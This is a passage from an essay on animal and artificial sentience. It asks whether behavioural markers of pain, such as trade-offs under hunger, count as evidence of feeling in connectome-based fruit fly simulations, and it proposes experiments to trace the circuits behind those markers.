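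In an essay reprinted by York University's news site YFile (2023), Andrews and Birch describe a common reason to discount behavior as evidence of feeling. In what they call the "gaming problem", a system without feelings draws on human data to produce behavior that people find convincing, whether or not it intends to. Their embodied example is a robotic patient from Imperial College London that helps trainee doctors learn how hard to press. The robot registers pressure and converts it into a pained expression modeled on human faces. That expression is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot makes it because engineers designed it to.

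The Ethics Blog (2025) applies the point to artificial systems generally and concludes that behavioral and functional markers can't count as evidence of experience in them. That conclusion is too broad for virtual flies, which differ in how much training they received. Nobody trained the network that Minnick and colleagues ran, but Flybody and FlyGM learned to move by imitating flies, so their lifelike gait is a product of training, much as the robot's grimace is a product of programming.

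Andrews and Birch make an exception for a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain, much as Birch does in his later rule for sentience candidates. They would treat such an emulation like the animal itself, but they identify a difference between the animal and a system trained to imitate it.

A model can also be fitted without any training. Suppose a developer tries 50 ways of connecting a connectome to a body and posts a video of the one that grooms. The developer has selected the behavior because it looks right, even though no algorithm adjusted the model. Minnick and colleagues guarded against this in their pathway tests by setting the criteria in advance. Anyone else who claims that an untrained model shows a marker should do the same, and also report how many versions they tried.

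### Does shared ancestry justify a difference?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch notes that a researcher needn't worry about whether a mouse knows what people find persuasive. A fly doesn't know this either, so it doesn't game tests for sentience. But an untrained connectome model doesn't know it any more than a fly does, so anyone who counts a behavior as evidence of sentience in flies but not in that model needs to point to some other difference between them.

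McClelland quotes the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who thinks markers work for animals because animals and humans inherited broadly similar kinds of minds from common ancestors. Shevlin thinks trace conditioning is unlikely to depend on consciousness in a machine, though it may in an animal.

This is a strong reason to treat a chimpanzee differently from a robot, but it is weaker for a fly. According to Andrews and Birch, the last common ancestor of humans, bees and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. They think it may have been sentient, but that sentience may also have evolved separately in arthropods, the group that includes insects. If it did, flies didn't inherit sentience from an ancestor they share with us. The case for fly sentience would then depend on evolution having solved a similar problem in a similar way, and a faithful model copies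 that solution along with the rest of the wiring.

The remaining difference between a fly and an accurate emulation of it is physical, since the fly is made of cells and the emulation runs on computer chips. That difference may be decisive, but functionalists and their critics disagree about whether it is, and no marker can settle their dispute. So ancestry gives us some reason to treat a fly differently from a robot designed to wince, but little reason to treat it differently from an accurate emulation.

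### What a good model can test

Modelers can fairly reply that they try to match more than behavior. A good model also predicts which neurons will fire, in what order, and what the animal will do after an intervention nobody has tried yet. Unlike a video of a walking fly, these predictions test an account of how the brain works.

Minnick and colleagues, for example, gave their simulated smell receptors a 60 ms pulse of odor. Activity reached the descending neurons within 12 ms, the mushroom body within 18 ms and the leg motor neurons within 24 ms. Activity from a looming shape reached the descending neurons within 6 ms. Researchers could check these figures with electrodes, and a model with the wrong wiring would be unlikely to get them all right. Minnick and colleagues also point to simulations of the nerve cord that identified a small circuit for the walking rhythm, and to networks built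 on the map of the visual system that predict how particular neurons respond to images.

Inferring neural activity from wiring requires caution. When the properties of individual neurons are unknown, many patterns of activity can be compatible with the same wiring. In the nematode, signals don't spread as expected from the anatomy.

None of this shows whether a mechanism comes with feeling, but it can show which mechanism lies behind a marker, and that affects how strong the marker is as evidence. Brown and Birch argue that a trade-off counts for more or less depending on the neurons that produce it. Testing a model's predictions about those neurons is one way to find them.

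### Finding the circuit behind a marker

Flies seem to need the fan-shaped body both to avoid harmful stimuli and to learn to avoid them. When Adamo reviewed this work in 2019, nobody knew how signals about harm get there or how they go on to move the fly. A model that includes the brain and nerve cord could help as follows:

1. Give the model realistic background activity, switch on the leg's nociceptors, and record which neurons carry the activity to the fan-shaped body.
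2. Delete the candidate cell types one at a time to find those the signal can't do without, and check that a rewired control doesn't pick out the same ones.
3. Write down what should happen in a living fly. Silencing one cell type might abolish learned avoidance, for instance, but leave the immediate jump intact.
4. Breed flies in which light silences those cells, and have someone test them without knowing which flies are which.

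If the prediction held, biologists would know where the path to a quick escape separates from the path to learning. They could then test Adamo's claim that insects handle harm in separate streams by silencing the connections between the fan-shaped body and the mushroom body. Her claim would look stronger if nothing changed, and weaker if flies could still learn about heat and still wanted sugar but could no longer weigh one against the other.

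A second experiment could test why hungry flies are less likely to jump away from extreme heat. Hunger might weaken the harm signal before it reaches the circuits that choose what to do. Alternatively, the signal might reach those circuits at full strength but be outweighed by the search for food. Only the second arrangement puts harm and reward on a common scale. A model with hunger signals could predict which neurons would respond less to heat in a hungry fly under each arrangement. Researchers could then image those neurons in hungry and fed flies.

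If hunger works like a volume knob, this trade-off would be much weaker evidence of pain, both in flies and in any simulation that showed it. If the fly's brain does compare the two, the trade-off would keep its value as evidence, and a simulation that made the comparison through the same neurons would be a more serious candidate for feeling. In either case, the model would have shown researchers where to look in the living fly.

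Work like this suits the fruit fly particularly well. Chittka and colleagues note that no single line of research formally demonstrates consciousness in insects, and they want several kinds of evidence gathered in the same species. In the longer term, Andrews and Birch hope to learn from brain features shared by vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. If sentience evolved separately in these three groups, the shared features might be the ones that matter for sentience. A tested model of the fly would describe its circuits precisely enough for researchers to look for the same computations in an octopus or a mouse. They would still rely on markers to decide which animals to compare, so if flies don't feel, including them would point researchers toward the wrong features.
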